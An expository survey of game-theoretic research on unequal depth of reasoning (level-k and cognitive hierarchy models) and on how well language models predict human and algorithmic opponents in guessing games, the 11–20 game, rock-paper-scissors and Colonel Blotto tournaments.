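# Unequal depth of reasoning and one-sided modelling between people and AI systems

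## What does it mean to reason more deeply about another player?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes also depend on what other people decide. Before naming a price, a bidder in an auction has to predict what rival bidders will do, while they try to predict what that bidder will do. Classical theory resolves this circularity by assuming that everyone reasons without limit and that everyone's expectations are correct. Experiments since the 1990s suggest that most people think only one or two steps ahead about others.

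Players who stop reasoning about each other at different points have unequal depth of reasoning. The topic has become more important in practice because AI systems can learn to predict people from large records of their behaviour, while those people may have little idea what the systems will do. This is one-sided modelling, where one player can predict the other well but not vice versa. How much this matters depends on the game and on what the stronger player is better at, since "models the other player better" can refer to several different abilities. The topic is usually introduced with a number-guessing game.

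### Guessing two-thirds of the average

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had groups of 15 to 18 people play a game in which everyone writes down a number from 0 to 100, at the same time and without talking. Whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a fixed prize, and ties split it. The idea goes back to John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers try to pick the faces that other readers will pick. Keynes's readers try to match the average opinion itself. Nagel points out that an experimenter can't tell one step of reasoning from the next in a pure matching game, whereas each further step changes the guess when the target is two-thirds of the average.

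Suppose a player thinks the others are choosing at random. Their average should be about 50, so the number to aim for is 33.3. That is the player's best response, the action with the highest expected payoff given what the player expects the others to do. But someone who expects everybody else to get this far expects an average of 33.3, and should guess 22.2. The next step gives 14.8, then 9.9, then 6.6. After n steps the guess is 50 × (2/3)ⁿ, which gets as close to 0 as you like without arriving. (This ignores the player's own pull on the average. In a group of 15 the first step is really about 32.6.)

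Everyone guessing 0 is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. If everyone guesses 0, the target is 0 and nobody gains by changing their guess. In any other set of strategies, the highest number that anyone might choose is above 0. Two-thirds of the average is below that number, so whoever chooses it would do better to guess lower.

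Repeatedly ruling out guesses that are too high also leads to zero. The average cannot exceed 100, so a guess above 66.7 never makes sense. If everyone sees that, a guess above 44.4 makes no sense either, and after that nothing above 29.6 does. Each further step requires another belief about the other players, first that they are rational, then that they think the others are rational, and so on.

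Zero is poor practical advice. The first-round average in Nagel's two-thirds sessions was 36.7, so the target was 24.5. A player who worked out the equilibrium and guessed zero would have lost to one who stopped at 22.2. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) splits equilibrium into the assumptions that players respond rationally to their beliefs and that those beliefs match what the others actually do. The second assumption fails for a player who guesses zero in a group like Nagel's.

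### Level-k and the cognitive hierarchy

Level-k models assume that players respond rationally to their beliefs, but not that those beliefs are correct. A level-0 player does not reason about others. A level-1 player best-responds to the belief that the others are level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to the belief that they are level 1, and so on. In the guessing game, players at levels 0 to 3 guess 50, 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8, which are the steps above.

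A player's level tells us very little about what she will do unless we also specify the level-0 anchor, the behaviour assumed for people who do not reason about others. The theory does not supply this anchor. Nagel sets it at 50, either because random guesses average out there or because 50 is the number that stands out. Liu and Ziegler (2025), in *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, study two-player games in which the anchor is left open and each player is assumed only to take the other to be of a lower level. They prove that the theory then excludes only actions that are not a best response to any belief, for level-7 players as well as level-1 players.

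There is a second oddity. A level-7 player believes that everyone else is at exactly level 6, which is a strange thing to believe about a room full of people. Camerer and colleagues replace it with a cognitive hierarchy, in which each player best-responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. They wanted the levels to thin out higher up, on the grounds that working memory runs short, so they let the ratio of level-k players to level-(k−1) players shrink in proportion to 1/k. That yields the Poisson distribution:

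f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

Here f(k) is the share of players at level k, and τ (tau) is the average number of steps. Camerer and colleagues suggest 1.5 as a value that works across many games. A player at level k has the proportions below k right and gives zero weight to everyone at level k or above:

g_k(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + … + f(k−1)] for h < k, and 0 otherwise.

With τ = 1.5, a level-2 player thinks that 40 per cent of the others are level 0 and 60 per cent are level 1. That player expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and guesses 26.7.

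| Level | Share of players (τ = 1.5) | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.3% | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.5% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25.1% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 12.6% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 4.7% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

The two columns of guesses soon diverge. Level-k guesses fall towards zero, while cognitive hierarchy guesses settle at about 22.3, which is two-thirds of the average guess in this population. The deepest thinkers in a cognitive hierarchy therefore have nearly correct beliefs about the other players and would gain almost nothing from another step of reasoning. In the level-k model, however, each extra step makes a player's beliefs less accurate.

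### Depth, accuracy and capacity

A player can reason more deeply without predicting better, so it helps to distinguish depth, accuracy and capacity. Depth is the number of steps of "I think that you think" that a player carries out. Accuracy is how well the player's predictions match what the other player does. Capacity is the player's memory and computation, which determine how much past play it can hold and how many possibilities it can work through before it has to move.

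In rock-paper-scissors, a player can reason more deeply than another and still predict the opponent less accurately. Suppose a non-reasoner always throws rock. A level-1 player expects rock, throws paper and wins. A level-2 player expects paper, throws scissors and loses to the non-reasoner. *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) makes the general point that an agent that fixes its level at k may do badly against anyone who is not at level k−1.

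A player can also predict an opponent accurately without reasoning deeply. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) broadly defines a model of another agent, often called an opponent model in competitive games, as a function that takes in some of the record of play and returns a prediction. One of the oldest examples, fictitious play (1951), counts an opponent's past moves and expects each move as often as it has come up before. Someone who notices that an opponent throws rock half the time can always answer with paper and come out ahead on average, provided the other throws split evenly, without any theory of the opponent's mind. An AI system trained on millions of human choices could do this on an enormous scale with no nested beliefs. Recursive reasoning is one of seven families of methods that the survey covers.

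Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested depth and accuracy separately. They had four language models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B, none of them among the strongest now available) play four games in which every level up to at least the ninth has its own move. In one condition, the model received a description of how deeply its opponent reasoned. Three of the four models chose exactly the right move in 71 to 93 per cent of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41 to 54 per cent, and its usual error was to stop one step short. In the other condition, the model saw only 30 of the opponent's past moves and had to work out the level for itself. Even with little noise in those moves, results ranged from 80 per cent or better in one game to under 3 per cent in another,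 where players make competing demands on a fixed sum. In an all-pay auction, the models were mostly one level off, a much milder failure. Oddly, the models correctly identified level-0 opponents but then reasoned several steps past them.

Both depth and accuracy depend on capacity. A level-k player in a cognitive hierarchy has to repeat every calculation the lower levels make before adding its own, so deeper reasoning takes more computation. Accuracy can also require a lot of computation. Even when the other player is a simple machine with a finite number of internal states, learning those states from its behaviour is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. But spare capacity does not always make deeper reasoning useful. Albrecht and Stone cite work by de Weerd and colleagues on artificial agents playing repeated rock-paper-scissors and negotiation games, where going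 deeper than level 2 brought no significant benefit.

Researchers can also estimate some of these abilities separately. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) models play in rock-paper-scissors with one parameter for a player's depth of reasoning and another for how strongly the player reacts to evidence about the opponent's level. Two people of equal depth can therefore differ a good deal in how quickly they work out their opponent's level.

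One-sided modelling, as defined above, is a matter of accuracy. It can come from a gap in depth of reasoning, or from a long memory and a good count of the other player's past moves.

### Why the ignorance runs one way

When two players reason at different depths, the shallower one cannot see the gap. Suppose Ann is a level-1 player, whose only model of another player is a non-reasoner, and Ben is a level-2 player, who models Ann. To predict Ben by simulating him, Ann would have to simulate someone who is simulating her, and that inner copy of her would need the prediction she is trying to make. Either the chain never ends or she cuts it off at some point, and if she cuts it off so as to predict Ben correctly, she has become a level-3 player. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, connect this problem to the logical paradoxes of self-reference and hold that it affects every recursive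 scheme of this kind.

Meanwhile, Ann sorts Ben's behaviour among the types she can represent, all of which are non-reasoners of some kind. Careful updating on the evidence does not help her, because Ben's actual type is not among them, and a deeper player who knows how she updates can feed her evidence that leads her to the wrong type. Ben does not have this problem when modelling Ann. Albrecht and Stone note that recursive methods build in this asymmetry by having each agent believe that its own beliefs go deeper than the other's, which cannot be true of both.

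The argument applies only to prediction by simulating the other player's reasoning. A shallower player can still count the other's past moves, so someone who thinks five steps ahead but throws scissors every time is easy to beat. Alon and colleagues also allow that the shallower player may notice that something does not fit, without being able to say what.

A person who plays at level 1 may still be able to reason more than one step. A strong chess player might guess 33.3 because she thinks everyone else is guessing at random, and would switch to 22.2 if she expected them to guess 33.3. Liu and Ziegler reasonably complain that "level-k" has always been ambiguous between a hard limit on reasoning and a low opinion of the other players. In their framework, everyone can reason without limit, and the levels come from beliefs alone. Alaoui, Janezic and Penta (2026), in *Reasoning about Others'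 Reasoning*, say that recent experiments often point to beliefs, though it is still unclear how generally this holds. Ann can overcome her blindness if she merely underrates Ben, but not if two steps are beyond her.

### Mutual knowledge and common knowledge

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group when everyone knows it. It is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), students arrive for a class, each knowing that the instructor will be late and perhaps thinking that she alone knows. At this point, the instructor's lateness is mutual knowledge. It becomes common knowledge when one student says out loud that the instructor will be late again, although nobody has learned anything new about the instructor.

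Many theorists regard common knowledge as necessary for coordination, but no one can keep in mind the endless list of "she knows that he knows" that it involves. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, propose that people keep track of a few layers and treat an event that everyone openly witnessed as grounds for assuming the rest.

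In the guessing game the rules can be common knowledge easily enough: Nagel had the instructions read aloud. Getting from 100 all the way down to 0 takes more, namely common knowledge that everyone is rational. Between players of unequal depth this is missing, and one can say at which layer it gives out. With Ann at level 1 and Ben at level 2, Ben knows that Ann responds rationally, while Ann thinks Ben picks at random. So "both players are rational" is not even mutual knowledge. Move them up to levels 2 and 3. Now each believes the other to be rational, and both are right, so the fact is mutual knowledge. But Ann takes Ben for a level-1 player who thinks that she picks at random, and there she is wrong. Each step she adds pushes the break one layer higher without removing it. (Two players of equal depth are no better off, since each takes the other to be a step lower. With a gap of exactly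 one step, only the shallower player is mistaken.)

Saying it aloud, as the student did, helps in some cases. If Ann stopped at level 2 because she expected little of Ben, openly announcing that Ben thinks three steps ahead will change what she does. If she can only manage two steps, she will know that Ben is ahead of her but still be unable to work out what he will choose.

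## How many steps ahead do people think?

Most people playing a game like Nagel's for the first time choose as if they were thinking one, two or three steps ahead. Experimenters have found this in games with quite different structures. It is much harder to find out whether people stop there because they can't think further ahead or because they don't expect the other players to think many steps ahead.

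### Guessing games

Nagel ran ten sessions with 166 people in all. In seven of them the target was a half or two-thirds of the average, and none of the 115 players in those sessions opened with 0. Almost half of their opening guesses were near step 1 or step 2, and 6 to 10 per cent were at step 3 or beyond. The range that counts as "near" is fairly wide. With a target of two-thirds, for example, any guess from 20 to 25 counts as step 2. Many guesses also fell between the steps or above 50, but guesses still clustered around the steps more than chance would explain.

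Each group played four rounds and saw the results after every one. The guesses fell, and where the target was half the average, more than half of them were below 1 by the last round. Most players were not learning to reason more deeply, though. The most common choice in each later round was still two steps down, counting from the previous round's average, which kept falling, instead of from 50. Nagel explains the changes by a simple rule of thumb, in which players who had aimed too high relative to the last average aimed lower next time, and those who had aimed too low aimed higher. About 73 per cent of the changes fit this rule.

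A single guess can also mislead, because different lines of reasoning can produce the same number. Someone might rule out everything above 66.7, assume that the others' guesses are spread evenly over what is left, and guess two-thirds of the midpoint. That comes to 22.2, which is also what a level-2 player guesses.

Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, distinguished such rules by having each of 88 people play 16 different games, with a new partner every time and no feedback. Each player had her own range of permitted guesses and her own target, such as 0.7 or 1.5 times her partner's guess. Small changes in these numbers can make the rules predict very different guesses. In one game, the first player's target is 0.7 and her partner's is 1.3. The product of the targets is below 1, and the first player's equilibrium guess is 300, the bottom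 of her range. If her partner's target is raised to 1.5, the product exceeds 1 and her equilibrium guess becomes 500, the top of her range. A level-1 player's guess stays the same because she doesn't consider her partner's target.

Of the 88 players, 43 made the exact guess of one type in at least seven games, although every game allowed 200 or more different guesses. Twenty were level 1, twelve were level 2, three were level 3 and eight played the equilibrium. Costa-Gomes and Crawford then analysed the rest statistically, along with a record of which numbers people had looked up on the screen before guessing. In total, they could reliably place 55 players: 29 at level 1, 14 at level 2, one at level 3, ten at the equilibrium, and one who seemed to anticipate how people really play. The other 33 players, more than a third, fit no type well.

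Camerer and colleagues suggest an average of 1.5 steps, which is in line with these counts. In *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions*, Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona (2017) tested Camerer and colleagues' assumption that players expect a mixture of lower levels by having some participants predict what others had chosen. The predictors often expected a few naive players and others who best-respond to them, much as the model assumes.

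### The 11–20 money request game

*The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) presents a game designed to prompt step-by-step reasoning and little else. Each of two players asks for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, and receives it. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives another 20 shekels. Someone who ignores the other player asks for 20. A level-1 player expects that and asks for 19, hoping to collect 39. Level 2 asks for 18, level 3 for 17, and so on. The arithmetic is easy, and 19 is still the best reply if non-reasoners choose in many other ways, including at random.

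The players were economics undergraduates in Tel Aviv who had not studied game theory. Arad and Rubinstein also tried two variants. In one, a player who asks for 20 wins the bonus if the other asks for 11, which makes 20 slightly more attractive. In the other, every number below 20 guarantees the same 17 shekels, so a further step down costs nothing.

| Request | Level | Original game (108 players) | 20 can win the bonus (72 players) | Further steps cost nothing (53 players) |
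|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6% | 13% | 15% |
| 19 | 1 | 12% | 47% | 40% |
| 18 | 2 | 30% | 22% | 21% |
| 17 | 3 | 32% | 10% | 9% |
| 11 to 16 | 4 or more | 20% | 7% | 16% |

In the original game's equilibrium, players randomise and ask for 15 or 16 half the time, but only 7 per cent of the students asked for either. The bottom row probably overstates how many students reasoned deeply. When Arad and Rubinstein asked for explanations, students who had chosen a number below 17 often said they had guessed, and only one described a fourth step.

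People did not take more steps when further steps were free, so the cost had not been holding them back. In the variant that favours 20, the share at three steps fell from 32 to 10 per cent. The two forms were handed out at random in the same classrooms, so the students who got this variant were presumably no less able than their neighbours. More of them seem to have expected an opponent who asks for 20, and the best response to that is one step. In the original game, a fourth step would not have earned more than a third. Against the requests that students actually made, a request for 17 would have earned 23 shekels on average, and a request for 16 would have earned 22.4. Fitting a cognitive hierarchy to the original game, Arad and Rubinstein get an average of 2.36 steps, well above 1.5.

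### Ring games

All of these measurements start from an assumption about non-reasoners. *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* (Kneeland, 2015) avoids such an assumption by using a four-player ring game. For players 1, 2 and 3, payoffs depend on their own choice and the next player's. Player 4 has a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do. Each participant plays two such games in all four positions. The games differ only in player 4's payoffs, which make a different choice dominant in each.

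In position 4, a rational person notices the change and switches. In position 3, her payoffs are the same in both games, so she has a reason to switch only if she expects player 4 to be rational. In position 2, she must also believe that player 3 expects this, and position 1 adds one more layer of belief. A person who still responds correctly to the change when she is further from player 4 is reasoning more steps ahead.

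Kneeland found that 93 per cent of her subjects were rational, 71 per cent also believed that others were rational, and 44 per cent also believed that others held that belief. Only 22 per cent went one layer further. So 44 per cent took at least three steps, far more than in Nagel's sessions. Ring games may make the reasoning easier to find, since they set out the chain one player at a time. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2021) warn that the choice of game can distort a person's measured order of rationality badly enough to invalidate it, and they propose a modified ring game to avoid this.

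### Limited ability or low expectations?

A player who expects her opponents to reason only a few steps stops early, so the level an experimenter observes is only a lower bound on what she can do. Arad and Rubinstein suspect that both belief and ability affect where players stop. They think the students stopped because they didn't expect others to go past two steps, and that this expectation may itself come from a general human difficulty with nested thoughts. They cite psychologists who found that most people lose track of a sentence with four layers of "A thinks that B thinks". The game is easier than such a sentence, though, because a player only has to remember the last answer and subtract one.

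An experimenter can separate people's reasoning ability from their beliefs about an opponent by fixing those beliefs. Costa-Gomes and Crawford had another 148 people play against a computer, after teaching them the rule it followed and how to work out its guesses. A large majority found the right replies, even when the computer played the equilibrium, so they could evidently do the calculations. This doesn't show that they would have found the reasoning unaided, and the experimenters had sent home anyone who failed a test on the training.

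Chen, Fong and Lin (2023), in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, had 293 students in Taiwan play ring games and two-person guessing games, once against computers and once against choices that fellow students had made. They told the players that the computers aimed to earn as much as possible, expected everyone else to do the same, and took everyone to know this about them, but left them to work out what the computers would choose. In the guessing games, 30 per cent played at the top level against the computers, compared with 16 per cent against the students' choices, because some people had expected less reasoning from their fellow students. Taking each person's lower result from the two kinds of game, around 70 per cent still reasoned fewer than three steps ahead against the computers. If anything, the description of the computers should have helped, since it hints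 at how to reason, though Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it may have confused some players.

Alaoui and colleagues instead changed a player's understanding of the game while leaving her beliefs about her opponents alone. Their 180 students in Barcelona played a version of the 11–20 game with a small bonus for ties. Some then received a tutorial on best responses and iterated reasoning, which contained nothing about how people usually play, and played again against people who had not received it. If a student had stopped at level 3 only because she thought little of her opponents' reasoning, the tutorial gave her no reason to change. If she now went deeper, she had been limited by her own understanding. This was true of a large fraction of the students when they faced opponents they regarded as more sophisticated.

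Even that limit need not be fixed. In an earlier model by Alaoui and Penta, thinking takes effort, and people continue only as far as the stakes justify. Players in their experiments chose as if they had reasoned more deeply when the stakes were higher. This might have been because they thought harder themselves or because they expected their opponents to. To separate these explanations, Alaoui and colleagues raised the stakes for one player only and paired her with a choice someone else had already made in a low-stakes game against a third person. The opponent's reasoning was therefore unchanged, so any extra depth came from her own effort. They conclude that a significant fraction of people do take other players' incentives to think into account. Their results are for small sums, since each token was worth five euro cents and a safe request of 20 earned one euro.

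### Cognitive ability and experience

Chen and colleagues gave their students three questions with tempting wrong answers. Each correct answer was associated with an extra 0.57 of a level in the guessing games against computers. Short-term memory for digits did not predict students' levels, which is some evidence against the idea that higher levels are rare because working memory is limited.

Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying Level-k Reasoning in Repeated Games*, looked for levels of reasoning in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, yet both do better if both cooperate. Every level from 1 upwards would defect in a single round, so Gill and Rosokha applied the levels to strategies for a whole match. They had 394 students play 25 matches, each time choosing one of ten strategies,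 such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move. In the first and last matches, the students also estimated how many others would choose each strategy. A level-1 player thinks all ten are about equally likely and picks one that does well against that mixture. A level-2 player expects others to choose the strategies that suit level-1 players, and picks one that does well against those. Always defecting can be the right choice at either level, so the students' estimates are needed to tell which level a student who chose it was using.

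In the first match, 15 per cent of the students fitted only level 1, 20 per cent fitted only level 2 and 35 per cent fitted both, allowing for errors that reduced the payoff by up to about 11 per cent. By the last match, the figures were 8, 33 and 26 per cent. Roughly two-thirds of the students therefore look like level-1 or level-2 players. These results are not evidence that people stop at level 2, because Gill and Rosokha left out higher levels, which they judged implausible in such a complicated game.

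Among students who fitted exactly one level, those who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of abstract reasoning were 9 percentage points more likely to be at level 2. Experience had a larger effect, raising that likelihood by 22 points between the first match and the last. Nagel found no such deepening, but over only four rounds. The 22-point rise may reflect more accurate expectations rather than deeper reasoning. After 24 matches, a student has seen a good deal of how people play and can drop the idea that all ten plans are equally likely, without thinking any harder about anyone's reasoning.

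### Does a level belong to the person or to the game?

A person's level of reasoning varies from game to game. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, had the same people play guessing games and undercutting games, and found only limited persistence. Cerigioni and colleagues found a correlation of 0.10 between a person's level in ring games and in guessing games like Nagel's. A level measured in one game is therefore not much use for predicting what that person will do in another.

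Defenders of level-k can reply that people's beliefs about other players vary from game to game even when their ability doesn't. The results of Chen and colleagues partly support this. Students' levels in the two kinds of game were related when they faced the computers, but any relation was too weak to detect when they faced other students' choices. Even against the computers, only 38 per cent showed the same level in both kinds of game, and most of those who took two steps in the ring games took one in the guessing games.

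The share of people who reason at a given level is steadier than any one person's level. Level-1 players made up 48 per cent of those facing students' choices in Chen and colleagues' guessing games, 49 per cent in Costa-Gomes and Crawford's and 50 per cent in those of Georganas and colleagues. So level-k is probably a better guide to what a group will do than to what any one member will do, at least within guessing games. The shares are quite different in ring games and the 11–20 game.

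The other standing complaint is that a researcher can pick the level-0 anchor after seeing the data. Arad and Rubinstein give the example of a hide-and-seek game, in which Crawford and Iriberri explained people's choices by assuming that certain hiding places attract non-reasoners. On that assumption, the best fit included many level-3 and level-4 players. Penczynski later studied the arguments people gave while playing the same game, and found that the players had no common starting point and that few went more than two steps from where they started. Even the 11–20 game, with its obvious anchor, has not ended the dispute. In *Explaining Behavior in the "11-20" Game*, Choo and Kaplan repeated it with two variants that keep the same equilibrium but change what level-k players should do, and found the level-k predictions inconsistent. They prefer a model in which players best-respond with some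 randomness.

Costa-Gomes and Crawford's results for 43 players are the best answer to the complaint about anchors. They used the usual anchor, a partner who guesses evenly across the permitted range, and 35 of the 43 still matched a level-k guess exactly in game after game. Kneeland avoids the problem by using no anchor, but Liu and Ziegler's proof implies that without one, an experimenter who learns from a ring game that Ann takes two steps still cannot tell what number she will write in a two-person guessing game.

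## How well do AI systems model people?

Some language models can carry out more steps of reasoning about another player than most people do, and some pick up an opponent's habits faster. Most of the evidence comes from games against artificial opponents, whose choices follow a rule. Comparisons with people's actual choices give more mixed results, which vary a good deal by model.

### How many steps can a model follow?

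As late as 2024, most language models reasoned less deeply than people. Lee and Kader (2024), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, had six models play Nagel's guessing game, the 11–20 game and the two-person guessing games of Costa-Gomes and Crawford. In the first two, every model could find the best reply when told what the others would choose, but five of the six did worse than people when they had to work that out for themselves. The sixth, o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to work through problems step by step, outperformed people in most of the games.

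These games are famous, so a model may remember the answers from its training data. They are also weak tests because different depths of reasoning can lead to the same action. Suppose two players each claim part of a pool of items, and neither gets anything if together they claim more than there is. The best response to any claim is to take everything that is left. If a level-0 player claims the apples, a level-1 player claims the rest, and a level-2 player claims the apples again, so an observer can't tell level 2 from level 0. Zhang and Sarkar therefore require that each depth, up to the highest one tested, lead to a different action.

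They adapted three known games to meet this condition and designed a fourth, in which five players form a ring. Each player picks a number from 1 to 20 and receives that amount. Picking exactly 3 less than the neighbour on the left earns a bonus of 10, and picking exactly 7 more than the neighbour on the right earns a bonus of 3. Non-reasoners pick 20, level-1 players 17, level-2 players 14 and level-3 players 11. Against neighbours who pick 11, picking 8 earns 8 + 10 = 18, while picking 18 earns 18 + 3 = 21. Level-4 players therefore pick 18, and the next five levels pick 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. A model that had only learned to subtract 3 at every step would wrongly pick 8 at level 4.

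When told the opponent's level, three of Zhang and Sarkar's four models were usually exactly right, even at depths of up to ten steps. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, tended to stop one step short but still came within one level in 91 to 100 per cent of trials. The individual best responses in its written reasoning were nearly always correct, so its mistake was in the number of steps.

When the models had to infer the level from past moves with little noise, they did best in the modified 11–20 game, followed by the ring game (right in 55 to 66 per cent of trials) and the all-pay auction (10 to 18 per cent), and almost always failed in the game of competing demands. They did better when their written reasoning mentioned that the opponent was thinking about their own choice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 40 per cent of such trials and 19 per cent of the others, but it made such a remark in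 only 6 per cent of trials. These figures combine different games, so part of the gap may come from which games prompted such remarks.

A model that can reason about an opponent's incentives may not do so unprompted. *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) tested Llama 3.1, GPT-OSS and two versions of Qwen2.5, all of which researchers can download and examine internally. The tests used all 144 games in which two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes without ties. People, Llama 3.1 and both versions of Qwen2.5 scored near level 1. GPT-OSS, which writes out its reasoning before answering, scored 2.07.

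Ferraz and colleagues also recorded the models' internal activity. Using these recordings, a simple classifier could identify which action the model's own payoffs favoured, but it did no better than chance at identifying which action the opponent's payoffs favoured. This fits level-1 play, since a level-1 player does not need the opponent's payoffs. The result is weaker evidence about GPT-OSS, because that model's recordings began only after it had finished reasoning.

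### Learning an opponent's habits

A player who faces the same opponent round after round can do well by spotting patterns. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used records of 411 people playing 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against computer programs, and had four language models play the same programs. Seven of the 15 programs followed a simple rule nine times out of ten, such as playing whatever would have beaten the opponent's last move. The other eight looked for patterns in the player's moves and countered them. A player could exploit any of the 15 by working out how it chose its moves.

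Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did. Against the rule-following programs, their main advantage was speed, since people took longer to reach a similar win rate. None of the players could exploit the most complicated of these seven programs. Against the two hardest pattern-seeking programs, people's win rate was below the one-third expected from random play, while the three models stayed slightly above it. The fourth model, GPT-OSS 120B, did worse than people, and against the rule-following programs its win rate fell as the game went on.

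To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites computer programs to improve their score. Here, programs scored higher if they were short and predicted a player's next move well. The program that best described people, taking simplicity into account, counted how often the opponent had played each of the three moves. The programs for the two Gemini models kept nine counts, recording what the opponent tended to play after each previous move, and the program for GPT-5.1 kept 27.

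Counting how often each move follows each other move takes nine counts, which can be far more useful than three counts of how often each move is played. An opponent who cycles through rock, paper and scissors plays each a third of the time, so the three overall counts don't help predict the next move, but someone who tracks which move follows which can predict every one. Neither kind of counting requires nested beliefs. Wang and colleagues class people and all four models as level-1 players, because none of the programs represents an opponent who is reasoning about the player. They offer the programs as hypotheses that fit the data, and do not claim that anything like them runs inside a person or a language model.

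*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* seems to conflict with that result. In the study, 184 people and groups of GPT-5 agents played rock-paper-scissors against algorithms that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2, in blocks of 40 rounds. GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to the opponent and did better than people. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because the study fitted models with depth built in, whereas AlphaEvolve could find any short program. A large enough table of past moves can also predict an opponent who reacts to the player, and this could be mistaken for another step of reasoning.

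GPT-5 had no such advantage in the other game in that work, where an employee decides whether to work or shirk and an employer decides whether to inspect. Against a level-2 algorithm playing the employer, GPT-5 earned about as much as the 67 human players did. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned less than people, but all three earned more when they had to predict the employer's move before choosing their own, and GPT-4.1 then caught up with people. Good predictions cannot be the only reason for the improvement, because Gemini's earnings rose from 14.2 to 22.4 points per round although fewer than half of its predictions were right.

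### Do models expect too much of people?

None of those opponents was human. A guessing game against people is a more direct test, because the winning number depends on how deeply they reason. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) recreated 16 scenarios from earlier experiments with people. They told each of five models who its opponents were and that it belonged to the same group, then collected 50 answers per scenario. The models generally guessed lower than people had. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that language models tend to treat their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do.

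The models may still be right, because people tend to guess too high, as Nagel's players did. A fairer test compares the models' guesses with the target that people's choices would have produced.

| Opponents and target | People's average | Resulting target | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, half the average | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
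| Students, two-thirds | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Economics students, two-thirds | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Game theory conference audience, two-thirds | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

In 16 of these 20 cases, the model's average guess is closer to the target than people's average is. Eleven of the models' averages are too low and nine are too high. The low ones suggest that the model overestimated how deeply people would reason. Llama 4 Maverick's averages are too low every time, usually by a wide margin. The two GPT models' averages are slightly too low in Nagel's two-thirds game and too high in the other three, even against game theorists. So some models overestimate how deeply people reason, but this is not a general trait of language models.

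All five models adjusted their guesses in the right direction when the opponents changed, guessing lower against conference audiences than against students, and lower against high scorers on a test of reflective thinking than against low scorers. The wording of the game also mattered, which is less reassuring. When Alekseenko and colleagues presented it as a television contest with stones instead of numbers, Llama 4 Maverick's average guess was exactly 0 in ten of the 16 scenarios.

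With only two players, neither needs to estimate the other's guess. The average lies halfway between the two guesses, and two-thirds of it is always closer to the lower one, so the lower guess wins. Guessing 0 is therefore a dominant strategy. None of the 500 answers to the two-player scenarios explained this. Llama 4 Maverick's guesses averaged 0.88 against a conference audience but 18.66 against students, so it was evidently still responding to the opponent. People often miss the dominant strategy too. Alekseenko and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 10 per cent of students and 37 per cent of conference audiences chose 0.

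### A tournament of human and model strategies

Models had more trouble in a game with many more choices. Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Not Yet*, ran tournaments in a version of the Colonel Blotto game, in which two players divide a fixed budget among several contests. Each player spread 100 campaign trips over nine states. Whoever made more trips to a state won it, and whoever won more states won the match. The obvious plan is to make about 11 trips to each state. A player who expects that can give up one state and outbid the opponent in the other eight. A player who expects this response can give up a second state, and so on.

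In the last tournament, 207 strategies from people and 207 from 26 language models all played one another. People submitted all ten of the best strategies. On average, human strategies won 4.63 states per match and model strategies won 4.37. About 27 per cent of the models' strategies stayed close to the even split, compared with 7 per cent of people's. Nearly half of the people concentrated on five states, which was the most reliable way to score well provided they left a few trips for the other four. The models also reused the same numbers, and 43 per cent of the trip counts they assigned to states ended in 1, such as 11 or 21.

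Scores varied widely between models, some of which were very small. The published scores imply that the average human strategy earned about 238 points and the average model strategy about 175, but four models beat the human average: Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294, Grok 4 averaged 291, GPT-5 averaged 277 and OpenAI's o3 averaged 268. The winning human strategy earned 357. Entries closed in November 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform.

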